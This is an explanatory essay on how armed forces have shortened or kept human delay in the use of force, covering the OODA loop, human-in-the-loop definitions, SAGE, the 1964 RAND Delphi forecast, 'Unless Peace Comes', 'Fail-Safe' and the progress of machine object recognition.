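# Automated Weapons and the Removal of Human Delay from Military Command

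## What human delay in military command consists of

Human delay in military command is the time people add between detecting a possible target and using force against it. They spend it reading displays, checking the information, consulting colleagues, asking permission and sometimes holding back. Since the 1960s, scientists, officers and novelists have forecast that computers would take over weapons and that combat would become too fast for human decisions. Armed forces have partly acted on this forecast by cutting the delay almost to nothing in some kinds of combat, but they have deliberately kept it in others, above all in the control of nuclear weapons.

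*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) repeats the US definition of command and control as the exercise of authority by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Much of the delay comes from the need for this authority, because the person who sees the target is often not the person entitled to order the attack.

### The parts of the delay

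Sensing is the time a radar, camera or lookout needs to register that something is there, and transmission is the time the report takes to reach someone who can use it. Interpretation means working out what the report shows, such as a hostile aircraft heading for the coast. Deliberation means considering what to do about it, and authorisation means getting permission from whoever can give it. Hesitation is the time when a person who could act holds back because of doubt, fear or conscience.

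The early parts can use up all the time available. In the early 1950s the US Air Force ran the Ground Observer Corps, whose volunteers watched the sky for Soviet bombers through binoculars and telephoned the nearest air base. At its peak it had 305,000 volunteers at 8,000 posts. The historian Paul Edwards said in a public lecture, transcribed in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Computer Museum History Center, 1998), that the volunteers reported airliners and birds as bombers, and that an air base took so long to check a report that real bombers would already have arrived, so commanders ignored the calls. A radar with a data link does the same work in seconds without taking any decision away from a commander.

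Interpretation is harder to divide up. A machine can compute an aircraft's course and speed without taking over anyone's judgment, because this is arithmetic. Calling the aircraft hostile takes judgment, and so does choosing what to look at, though this is less obvious. AI agents are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal on their own. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, an agent that looks for information gains a share in the decision, because its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with. This can happen even if no one intended to give the agent a share.

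Software can also shorten deliberation by drawing up and ranking options, though the ranking will influence the choice. It can speed up requests for authorisation and the replies, but the authorisation itself is a human judgment, and the only way to save the time it takes is to give it in advance or do without it. Better information may shorten hesitation by settling a doubt, so that the person still decides but acts sooner, whereas a system that proceeds without waiting saves the same time by taking the decision away from that person.

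### The decision cycle

The usual argument for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. According to a paper on the website Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd was puzzled by the dominance of the American F-86 over the MiG-15 in the Korean War, and by the contest between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. His explanation was "fast transients", changes too quick for the opponent to keep up with. He described fighting as a repeated round of observing, orienting (making sense of what one observes), deciding and acting. Each round is a decision cycle, often called the OODA loop after its four initials, and the rate at which a force completes these cycles is its combat tempo.

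Boyd claimed that the side with the faster cycle wins because its speed affects how the enemy thinks. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (Slightly East of New, 2017) reproduces a slide on which he wrote that a force working inside its adversary's cycle appears ambiguous. The adversary cannot form a mental picture that fits what is happening, and falls into confusion and disorder.

US doctrine contains a simpler version of this idea, that success often depends on completing the cycle faster and more accurately than the adversary, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions. The study quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, who expected AI to improve the speed and accuracy of commanders' decisions. The Pentagon also predicts, in the targeting doctrine it revised without announcement in April 2026, that AI will shorten the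 "sensor to shooter cycle" and raise the tempo of operations, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The claim may not fully extend beyond the dogfight, because a fighter pilot senses, interprets, decides and fires alone, with little transmission or authorisation. A headquarters has a lot of both. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* objects to Boyd's loop, and to a later NATO cycle of collecting, deciding and effecting, because each describes a single decision-maker and leaves out the limits of authority and the communication between levels of command. Boyd's reason for valuing speed, that it upsets the opponent's mental picture, also doesn't apply to a missile already in flight. Speed matters there only because the defender has to fire before the missile lands. A force that acts quickly on a wrong identification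 completes its cycle but hits the wrong target, so the words "more accurately" in the doctrine matter as much as "faster". Boyd left lecture slides instead of publications, but he might have agreed with these limits, since INFORMS (2010), the society for operations research, records that he abhorred over-simplification.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's decision cycle. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave them standard definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

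In a hypothetical engagement, a warship's radar detects an object 24 kilometres away, heading straight for the ship at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound. It will arrive in 80 seconds. The captain wants to stop it at least 3 kilometres from the ship, a distance it will reach after 70 seconds. The ship's defensive missiles average 600 metres a second and take 5 seconds to travel that far, so one must be fired within 65 seconds of detection. The ship's computer needs 10 of those seconds to establish a track and work out where to aim, which leaves 55 seconds for people.

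With a person in the loop, the operator spends 15 seconds reading the display and checking for a friendly identification signal, then 20 seconds explaining the case to the captain, who takes 5 seconds to agree. The missile launches at 50 seconds, with 15 seconds to spare. If the operator is uneasy and asks for one more check, which takes 20 seconds, the missile launches at 70 seconds, which is too late.

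When the operator is on the loop, the computer announces at 10 seconds that it will fire in 20 more. The operator makes the same check, finishes at 25 seconds and has 5 seconds left to press the stop button, with no time to consult the captain. If the operator is still unsure at 30 seconds, the missile launches, whereas an undecided operator in the loop holds fire.

When humans are out of the loop, the missile launches at 10 seconds. People still make a judgment, but they make it earlier, perhaps by hours, when they switch the system on and set the kinds of object it may attack.

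If the object flies three times as fast, at 900 metres a second, the last useful moment to fire falls to about 18 seconds, and the object hits the ship at about 27. The captain's approval at 50 seconds comes too late. The on-the-loop countdown has to shrink from 20 seconds to 8, but the operator's check still takes 15, so the countdown ends before the operator knows whether to press the stop button. Human Rights Watch counted weapons with supervision this limited as fully autonomous because the person is effectively out of the loop.

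The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people. In general, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US defence policy. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 does use the phrase, to describe current practice. It envisions a move to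 "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in which the human would be on the loop rather than in it.

The arrangement often depends on how people choose to use the weapon rather than on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop" because it can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in the field, an operator still made the final decision on each target.

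### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Pentagon's, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full. The Pentagon explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop versions of the ship's defences are therefore autonomous weapons, but the in-the-loop version is not. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this definition the most commonly cited, and add that there is no accepted test for whether a given system is fully autonomous. States still dispute the legal wording.

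The definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service observes that the weapon's technical sophistication hardly matters, and a fairly simple device can qualify. The weapon needs a sensor and a description of what to attack, but it does not need artificial intelligence. As Anews explained in November 2026, the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, or where.

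Unlike an automated weapon, a remotely piloted drone has a human operator who chooses the target and fires, possibly from a continent away. Remote control takes the pilot out of danger but leaves every part of the human delay in place.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to accept or reject, and does not fire weapons itself. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, these systems sift intelligence in the observing and orienting stages of Boyd's loop, then generate and rank courses of action for the deciding stage. Militaries have used them since the 1970s. They shorten interpretation and deliberation but leave authorisation, at least formally, with a person.

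How much that person adds depends on how well their trust matches the machine's accuracy. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the ship's operator skips the 15-second check because the computer has labelled the object hostile. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it is accurate enough to trust, as when the operator orders a further check on a correct label and uses up the time left to act.

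### SAGE

In the 1950s, the US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network to defend North America against Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the existing air defence, which relied on telephones and hand-plotted tracks, was too slow for jet aircraft. George Valley, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a solution in Whirlwind, a computer that his colleague Jay Forrester had begun as the controller for a flight simulator. Whirlwind could respond to events as they happened, unlike other computers of the time, which were built for scientific calculation. According to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), the Air Force planned 46 control sites, called direction centres, and completed 22. The first began operating in 1958 and the last in 1963.

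Each centre's computing system had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and included two identical computers, one working and one on standby. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers, explain the division of labour in *Sage*, a description they wrote for visitors. Radars sent their readings down telephone lines. The computer combined them into one picture of the sky, followed every aircraft, redrew the operators' screens every two and a half seconds and sent steering instructions to interceptors. For the most urgent functions, such as guiding weapons, it took only several seconds to respond to input.

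More than a hundred Air Force personnel worked in each SAGE centre. The engineers kept them there partly because people recognised certain patterns better than any computer of the day, but mainly to make "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment". An Air Force film in the 1998 lecture shows how they handled an attack. Tracking operators pass an unidentified track to the identification section, which declares it hostile. Two senior directors assess the threat and assign it to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and hands the interception to an intercept director. The computer then steers the fighters while the intercept director watches. SAGE automated transmission and the arithmetic of interpretation, but left the judgment of hostility, the deliberation and the authorisation to people.

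Someone in the audience asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without human intervention. Les Earnest, who had worked on connecting weapons to the system, answered that it could not, because a launch always required two levels of people. Edwards added that the designers had considered allowing a launch without human intervention.

Earnest had also led the team that certified SAGE's Bomarc missile to carry a nuclear warhead, and he found that the missile could receive a firing command no person had sent. If both telephone lines to a launch site failed, the equipment there amplified the noise on the line into a random stream of signals. The team calculated that the noise would produce a valid firing command in a little over two minutes. A launch also required a heading, a speed and an altitude within a set time, so the missile would only raise itself upright and then abort. Two weeks after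 the team reported this, a missile in the suburbs of Washington raised itself and aborted. A simple repair made the equipment shut down when the second line failed.

SAGE never faced an attack, and it would probably have failed in one. Earnest said it could not track bombers that jammed its radars. In his first week, he asked a radar specialist what they did about jamming, and the specialist answered, "we shut down". Missiles had also replaced bombers as the main threat before the network was complete. SAGE still had more influence than its usefulness warranted. Volmar counts nearly two dozen military command systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended in some way from SAGE. Earnest traced their appeal to the display rooms, where visiting generals and members of Congress saw the subdued light and glowing blue consoles and concluded that this was the way to run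 a war.

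## The RAND expert forecast of 1964

SAGE was unusual in the 1950s because its computers kept up with events. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with an ordinary computer of the time. The commander formulates a problem on one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints 20 feet of numbers that yield only a tactic to test by simulation, by which time the battle is over. The computer accounts for less than six minutes of the delay, and the rest comes from the people and procedures around it.

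J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to work on problems together, exchanging questions and answers as colleagues do. He had some evidence that this would save time. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. In one case he spent several hours making six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that he had studied only himself. But if a military staff works in a similar way, much of its delay is clerical, and a computer could remove that delay without taking over any judgment.

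Licklider thought commanders needed such a partnership more than company presidents did, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. He warned against overdramatising "the ten-minute war", but said it would be dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Since nobody could take a commander away from work to learn to type, he expected military control centres to need computers that understood speech.

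He regarded the partnership as temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". During the partnership, people would set the goals, judge the results and deal with very improbable situations. Each such situation is rare, but he pointed out that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. Programmers cannot foresee every case, which is a practical reason, separate from any moral one, for keeping a person in a weapon's decision cycle.

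The Air Force estimate turned out to be far too early. *Licklider 1960*, a commentary on the website of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, doubted that it had come true even 64 years after the paper, because people still made the militarily significant decisions. But the estimate was about thinking and problem solving, and a machine can do much of both while a person makes the decision. Software that drafts and ranks courses of action already works this way.

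### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that did much of its work for the US Air Force, put similar questions to a larger group of experts in 1963 and 1964. It used the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinion without a meeting. Gordon (2016) explained in *The Delphi Method* that RAND's researchers distrusted meetings because the loudest person could prevail over someone with a better argument, and because people disliked changing their minds in front of their peers. Delphi therefore has two essential features. The experts do not know who else is taking part, and between rounds they receive a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for extreme ones.

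For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The 82 included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and only one military officer. Gordon and Helmer divided them into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

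The science panel's questions show the procedure most clearly. In the first round, its members suggested inventions that the world needed and might get within 50 years, and the authors reduced these to a list of 49. In the second round, each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of a series of periods. From these estimates the authors worked out the year by which that member thought the chance had reached 50 per cent. They reported the median, which divides the answers in half, and the two quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. In the third round, the authors asked members whose dates fell outside the general range for their reasons. In the fourth, they circulated those reasons and asked for new estimates.

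When the experts answered a question again, the gap between the quartiles of their answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. But closer agreement did not make the dates reliable. The median date for widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. The authors had reworded the question between rounds but were unsure whether this had caused the shift.

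Gordon and Helmer also found a regularity in the spread of opinion. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For an event with a median date of 1984, 20 years ahead, the range would be about 1977 to 1997, and a quarter of the experts would expect the event in the late 1990s or later.

### Computers and robots on the battlefield

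The weapons panel proposed 58 developments. It dropped 26 because most members thought them infeasible, ineffective or both, and kept the other 32. These included "automated tactical capability (battlefield computers, robot sentries, TV surveillance)" and the use of computers to correlate intelligence accurately. The panel also kept trained dolphins for finding submarines, the hypnotic recruitment of enemy populations and mind reading, so it was not especially cautious.

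Gordon and Helmer listed the 32 weapons in order of expected date, with the automated tactical capability nineteenth. The panel expected the middle of the list around 1974, and Gordon and Helmer described the capability as already in use in their picture of the world in 1984. The panel's date for it was therefore probably in the later 1970s. Military secrecy made these dates less reliable, because members who knew about current projects could not speak freely and the others were guessing. The dates also depended on political will, since the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons.

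The item's wording does not indicate who would decide to fire. A battlefield computer might only calculate, and a robot sentry might only raise an alarm. The automation panel came closer to this question when it forecast the "widespread use of automatic decision making at management level for industrial and national planning", with a median date of 1979 and quartiles of 1977 and 1997. That 20-year range is wider than usual for an event 15 years away, and almost all of it falls after the median, so a substantial minority thought 1979 much too soon.

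The panel did not think such decisions required a very intelligent machine. Its median date for a computer that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was 1990, eleven years later. It presumably had in mind decisions that people could reduce to rules in advance, which are also the easiest to hand over in combat.

In a table of civilian developments that might matter for weapons, Gordon and Helmer wrote that automatic decision-making could become an "aid in strategic and tactical combat direction", though they warned that this was their own extrapolation. The word "aid" suggests a system that helps a commander rather than one that acts alone, so the study forecast automation in war without clearly forecasting the removal of the human decision. The step from management to combat is also doubtful, because a planner can often correct a bad production target the following month,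 whereas a shell can't be recalled once it is fired.

### The case for a delayed response

The war-prevention panel considered human delay from the other side. In January 1964 its median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 per cent. Its members also divided the risk among four ways in which such a war might begin:

| How a major war would begin | Share of the risk |
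|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% |
| Escalation of a minor war already under way | 37% |
| Inadvertence | 11% |
| Surprise attack with no obvious crisis | 7% |

A force that can reply within minutes is most useful against a surprise attack, which the panel thought was the least likely way for a war to start. It considered an accidental war more likely, and in that case a quick reply is dangerous because it leaves less time to discover the mistake. The panel attributed 82 per cent of the risk to escalation. In a crisis, a government may benefit from moving its forces before the enemy does, but speed also forces both sides to act before they understand each other's intentions.

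The panel may have rated surprise attack as unlikely because American forces stood ready to retaliate, so these figures don't prove that fast weapons were useless. But retaliation can deter an attack without being quick if the weapons survive. The same reasoning underlies one of the panel's 42 proposals for preventing war, that both sides develop "invulnerable delayed-response weapons" incapable of surprise attack. A government with such weapons could wait until the first explosions, or longer, before deciding whether to retaliate, so it would lose nothing by checking a warning. Its enemy would have less reason to strike early out of fear.

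The panel rated this proposal highly desirable. It came third in Gordon and Helmer's approximate ranking, after stronger Western conventional forces and more secure command and retaliatory systems. Missile submarines, which the US Navy had begun to send on patrol in 1960, met half of the description. They were hard to find and did not have to fire quickly, but they could also fire first. A weapon that physically cannot attack by surprise is much harder to design, because it needs a delay that the owner cannot switch off and the enemy can verify.

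The list also included, further down, a proposal for new signals that would show a real intention to go to war unless the political situation changed, as general mobilisation had done in the past. Calling up an army took days, and the other side could watch it happen and respond. Missiles removed that interval, and the proposal was an attempt to replace it.

The two panels were not necessarily in conflict, because a government could automate its artillery and still want its nuclear missiles to be slow. But the war-prevention panel saw the escalation of a minor war as one of the two main dangers, and automated ground forces would fight in minor wars.

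### The forecast for 1984 against what armies had

Gordon and Helmer expected rapid mobility and "a highly automated tactical capability" to change ground warfare by 1984, along with a range of new weapons. The table compares the military parts of their forecast with what armed forces had by 1984.

| Forecast | Armed forces by 1984 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield computers | The US Army was fielding TACFIRE, a computer system that calculated artillery fire and passed messages to the guns | Right |
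| Robot sentries | No army had them in general service | Wrong |
| TV surveillance | Israel had flown drones with television cameras over Lebanon in 1982 | Right |
| Accurate correlation of intelligence by computer | Computers stored and sorted reports, but analysts still did most of the interpretation | Partly right |
| Rapid mobility | Jet transports could carry light forces between continents within days | Right |
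| Light rocket weapons for individual soldiers | Soldiers had shoulder-fired rockets, but these did not replace the rifle | Partly right |
| Small tactical nuclear weapons | Both superpowers had them | Right, but the US Army had them before 1964 |
| Non-lethal biological weapons | The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took force in 1975 | Wrong |
| Directed-energy weapons | Lasers measured distances and guided bombs, but were not in general use as weapons themselves | Wrong |
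| Effective ground-launched defence against long-range missiles | The United States had closed its only site in 1976, and the Soviet Union defended only the Moscow area | Wrong |
| Better submarine detection, and submarines that dived deeper | Both had happened, and a Soviet submarine reached about 1,000 metres in 1984 | Right |

Two of the three parts of the automated tactical capability had arrived, which is a good result for a forecast made 20 years ahead. But neither took over a human decision. The artillery computer sped up calculation and transmission, and the camera sped up sensing. The robot sentry might have replaced human judgment, because a sentry has to work out whether a figure at the fence is an enemy, a farmer or a returning patrol, and how to respond. Computers of the 1980s could not do this reliably.

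Machines could decide when to fire in places where almost anything approaching fast was a threat. From 1980 the US Navy fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that could find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The Navy had therefore begun to automate the decision to fire by 1984, but against missiles at sea, whereas the RAND forecast was about ground warfare.

The automation panel's date of 1979 was also too early. By then many companies used computers to reorder stock and schedule deliveries, but people still did industrial and national planning, using figures from computers. Gordon and Helmer's milder wording for 1984, "some types of decision making at the management level", was more accurate.

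The forecast is hard to score partly because of its questions. A single date for battlefield computers, robot sentries and television cameras cannot be right for all of them if they arrive decades apart. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that would develop gradually. RAND later published a much harsher judgment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which drew on about 150 Delphi studies and called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman objected that experts often did no better than laymen, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that the feedback might create agreement through group pressure instead of revealing it. He recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments had established its validity.

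Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were wrong. He was criticising the method, and a weak method can still produce some correct forecasts, as the table shows. The errors do tend towards optimism, though, and not only at RAND. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling reports on a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast, whose predictions also proved over-optimistic.

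Later reviews of the 1964 study were more favorable, partly because they were less strict about dates. Gordon listed organ transplants, oral contraceptives and automated translation among the successes, and fusion power, weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among the failures. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, made a similar selection. Neither scored the forecast of an automated battlefield. The 1964 forecast had automatic translating machines improving worldwide communication by 1984, but good ones came decades later. Translation is a success only if a forecast counts as correct whenever the thing eventually appears, and by that rule the robot sentry is a success too.

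## "Unless Peace Comes" (1968): computers in command and robots in the field

In 1968 Nigel Calder, a British science writer, published *Unless Peace Comes*, a collection of essays on future weapons. RAND's list had included a robot sentry four years earlier, but one chapter of Calder's book predicted that robots would replace human soldiers altogether. Calder asked specialists to write under their own names, so it is easier to see who was right and why than in the RAND study, which reduced the opinions of 82 people to median dates.

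The book has 14 chapters, according to Rider University's library catalogue: eleven on kinds of weapon or warfare, two on their implications and a summary by Calder. Contributors included the physicist John Cockcroft, a Nobel laureate, and André Beaufre, a French general. Harvey Wheeler, an American political scientist, wrote about computers in warfare in "The Strategic Calculators". In "Robots on the March", Meredith Thring, a professor of mechanical engineering in London, wrote about self-controlling weapons, an early name for autonomous weapons.

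Vivek Thangam, an engineer at the US Department of Energy, reviewed both chapters in *Struggling to See the Future*, published in April 2023 in War Room, the online magazine of the US Army War College. He called Wheeler's predictions "eerily accurate" and Thring "far too optimistic" about the pace of progress. His verdict on Thring is easy to confirm, but his verdict on Wheeler is a little generous, because much of what Wheeler offered was a set of distinctions, which later events can't prove wrong as they can a predicted date.

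### Wheeler's strategic calculators

Wheeler said the armed forces would use computers to control how weapons perform, to help form policy and make decisions, and to administer programmes and operations. All three uses had begun by 1968. SAGE had been steering interceptors for ten years, Pentagon analysts were comparing weapons by calculated cost and effect, and the services were using computers for pay and stores. Thangam found Wheeler's attention to logistics and politics refreshing.

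Each use affects delay at a different stage. A computer that aims a gun saves seconds during an engagement. One that keeps track of spare parts saves days beforehand by taking over clerical work, as Licklider wanted. A computer that helps to form policy may save no time in a crisis, but it influences what leaders believe when the crisis starts. If leaders have concluded from a simulation that an enemy's first strike would destroy most of their missiles, they will feel that they have only minutes to act, whether or not the simulation was right. They will have come to depend on the computer months earlier, when there was time to check the assumptions.

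Wheeler distinguished between weapons under direct digital control, in which the computer does everything, and weapons under supervisory control, in which people intervene. Engineers in chemical plants already used both terms. Under supervisory control, a plant's computer worked out the best settings and separate controllers moved the valves, whereas under direct digital control the computer moved the valves itself, as one did at a British soda works from 1962.

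In a weapon, direct digital control corresponds to a human out of the loop. Wheeler's other term, supervisory control, covers both in the loop and on the loop, even though the difference between them decides whether a missile launches when the operator is in doubt. The Pentagon counts the on-the-loop ship as an autonomous weapon, but by Wheeler's definition it is under supervisory control.

Thangam observes that Wheeler discussed broadly the same moral and technical implications as the current debate about drones and AI. This may be less because Wheeler had foresight than because the question was already old, since SAGE's designers had considered allowing a launch without human intervention more than a decade before he wrote.

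Wheeler also explained why mistakes and delays had become more dangerous, in passages that the philosopher Hannah Arendt quoted in *On Violence* (Arendt, 1970). He repeated an old maxim that a military outcome at odds with the deeper sources of a nation's power could not be stable. A country that lost the first battles could still win through its industry and population, as the United States did after Pearl Harbor. But Wheeler wrote that a few weapons could now wipe out all those other sources of power "in a few moments". Before nuclear weapons, a country might lose a battle by deciding slowly, but it usually had time to recover from a mistaken decision. Nuclear weapons could make either error fatal, which strengthened the case for both speed and caution.

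Wheeler described the rule of the contest between the superpowers as "if either 'wins' it is the end of both", so neither side could gain a worthwhile victory by making decisions faster.

### "Fail-Safe"

Wheeler had already treated the subject in fiction. In 1959 he published a short story, "Abraham '59", under a pen name, and he and the novelist Eugene Burdick expanded it into *Fail-Safe* (1962), a bestseller about an accidental nuclear attack. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised it during the Cuban missile crisis, and the book came out on 22 October, the day President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. Peter George sued over the plot's similarity to his novel *Red Alert* (1958), and the parties settled out of court.

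In the novel, American radar picks up an unknown aircraft, and the Strategic Air Command sends its bombers to their fail-safe points. They may go on to their targets only if a box on board receives a special attack code. The staff then identify the aircraft as an airliner off course and recall the bombers, but an unnoticed electronic fault sends the attack code to six of them.

Their commander, Colonel Grady, does hesitate. He tries to reach headquarters to check the order, but Soviet jamming blocks the call, and he takes the jamming as further evidence of war. Later the president tells him by radio that there is no war. Grady flies on because he has been trained to treat such a late recall as a Soviet trick. One bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. To prevent a general war, the president has an American crew destroy New York.

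The people at headquarters interpreted the warning correctly, and the false alarm ended before it caused any harm. The disaster began when a machine transmitted an order that no person had given. Les Earnest's team had found a real fault of this kind in the Bomarc missile. The fail-safe arrangement protects against a broken radio, because a crew that hears nothing turns back, but not against a false code. The 1964 film of the novel ends with a statement that the Defense Department and the Air Force say their safeguards make such events impossible.

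In Wheeler's later terms, the bombers were under supervisory control, with people at every stage. They could not intervene effectively because jamming cut Grady off when he was ready to doubt, and his training stopped him from doubting once the line was open again. The novel's Air Force had a sensible reason for that training, since an enemy might imitate the president's voice, but the hesitation that the training removed would have saved Moscow.

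The two governments had time to talk while the bombers flew to Moscow. American officers helped the Soviet air defences shoot down some of the bombers, and the president convinced the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident. These efforts prevented a wider war, though they did not save either city. If the fault had launched missiles instead, there would have been no crew to talk to and very little time to explain.

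### Thring's robots and the walking bomb

In his university laboratories, Thring built robots that climbed stairs, cleared a table and fought fires. He first applied for a patent on a walking machine in January 1967, the year before Calder's book appeared. *1967 – Centipede Walking Machine*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, describes a model with separately sprung legs. Two chains drove the legs and held them upright, and solid rubber pads for feet gave the machine a good grip on soft ground.

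Besides moving, a self-controlling weapon has to find its way, identify enemies, and aim and fire without a person steering it. Navigation and aiming were well advanced by 1968, at least for missiles, but recognition was not. Thring's fire-fighting robot had an easier task, because a simple sensor can find a fire that is hotter and brighter than the room around it. An enemy soldier, however, gives off the same heat as a farmer or a friendly soldier.

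Thring expected engineers to solve object recognition within a decade, by about 1978. Arendt quotes his conclusion that "within a very few years" robot soldiers would make human ones "completely obsolete".

The most striking machine in Thring's chapter was the Walking Bomb, a hypothetical, heavily armed robot with a nuclear device inside and armour to protect it. Its owner would order it to march on an enemy city, and it would shoot at enemies on the way and explode on arrival. Thring considered the horror of watching it approach and the chance that its owner would call off the attack if the two sides reached a diplomatic solution.

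The walking bomb comes close to what RAND's war-prevention panel had wanted in 1964, a weapon incapable of surprise attack. Its owner cannot make it fly, and the enemy can check where it is by looking. Walking nonstop at 5 kilometres an hour, it would take more than eight days to cover 1,000 kilometres. A jet bomber covers that distance in little over an hour and a ballistic missile in about ten minutes.

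But the panel also wanted its delayed-response weapons to be invulnerable, and eight days is long enough to mine the road, bomb the robot from the air or dig a ditch it can't cross. The German army had used a smaller weapon of this kind in the Second World War, the Goliath, a tracked explosive charge that an operator steered through a cable at little more than walking pace. It was easy to stop because it was slow and thinly armoured and its cable was exposed. Thangam thinks the walking bomb obviously would not have worked as a weapon, and he is surely right.

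It might not have slowed a war down either. A government with a nuclear bomb advancing on its capital would be tempted to fire its own missiles long before the bomb arrived, and from then on the war would move at the speed of the missiles. Thring's delay helps only if neither side uses its faster weapons.

Calling off the attack also requires a signal, which raises Colonel Grady's problem again. The robot must reject doubtful recall messages to avoid obeying a forged one, but it may then reject a real one. Good codes make forgery difficult, but the enemy can still jam the signal, so the designers would have to decide in advance whether the robot should stop or continue when it receives no signal. Stopping would let the enemy halt the attack with a jammer, while continuing could let a robot with a broken radio destroy a city after the diplomats have settled.

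The design also applies human delay unevenly. The owner can spend days reconsidering the nuclear explosion, but the robot fires its guns along the way without consulting anyone. The delay benefits the people of the city but not a farmer on the road whom the robot mistakes for a soldier.

### Object recognition since 1968

Thring's estimate of ten years was not unusual for its time. In 1966 Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned for a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Hopes for robot infantry were older. The 1950 Reuters dispatch *Mechanism in Warfare* reports that O. M. Solandt, the chairman of Canada's Defence Research Board, thought robots might replace the infantry in a third world war. Solandt said that scientists already had the necessary knowledge and that engineers only had to apply it.

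A quarter of a century after Thring, forecasters had become more cautious. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, Kurzweil (1993) expected self-reliant weapons that use machine vision to arrive several decades into the 21st century. He may have been too cautious, since drones were using machine vision to home in on targets in Ukraine by the mid-2020s.

Thangam said in 2023 that image recognition was still limited after more than half a century, even with machine learning and large data sets. Whether he was right depends on the task. In the annual ImageNet challenge, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The best program's error rate fell from about 26 per cent in 2011 to under 4 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had practised the task. By this standard, engineers had solved Thring's problem by 2015, 37 years after his deadline.

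The task was easier than a robot soldier's would be. The photographs came from the web, where most pictures show their subject clearly, and each belonged to one of 1,000 categories that the programs had learned in advance. A program also succeeded if the right name was among its five guesses, but a robot soldier whose guesses included both "soldier" and "farmer" would still have to decide whether to fire.

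A robot would also have to identify the same person correctly many times. Its camera records a figure on the road in hundreds of frames, from changing angles and distances. The software might label the figure a farmer in nearly all of them and a soldier in one. If the robot fires at the first "soldier" label, that one error makes it fire on a farmer. The designers can make it wait until many frames have the same label, but this restores some of the delay they eliminated by removing the operator.

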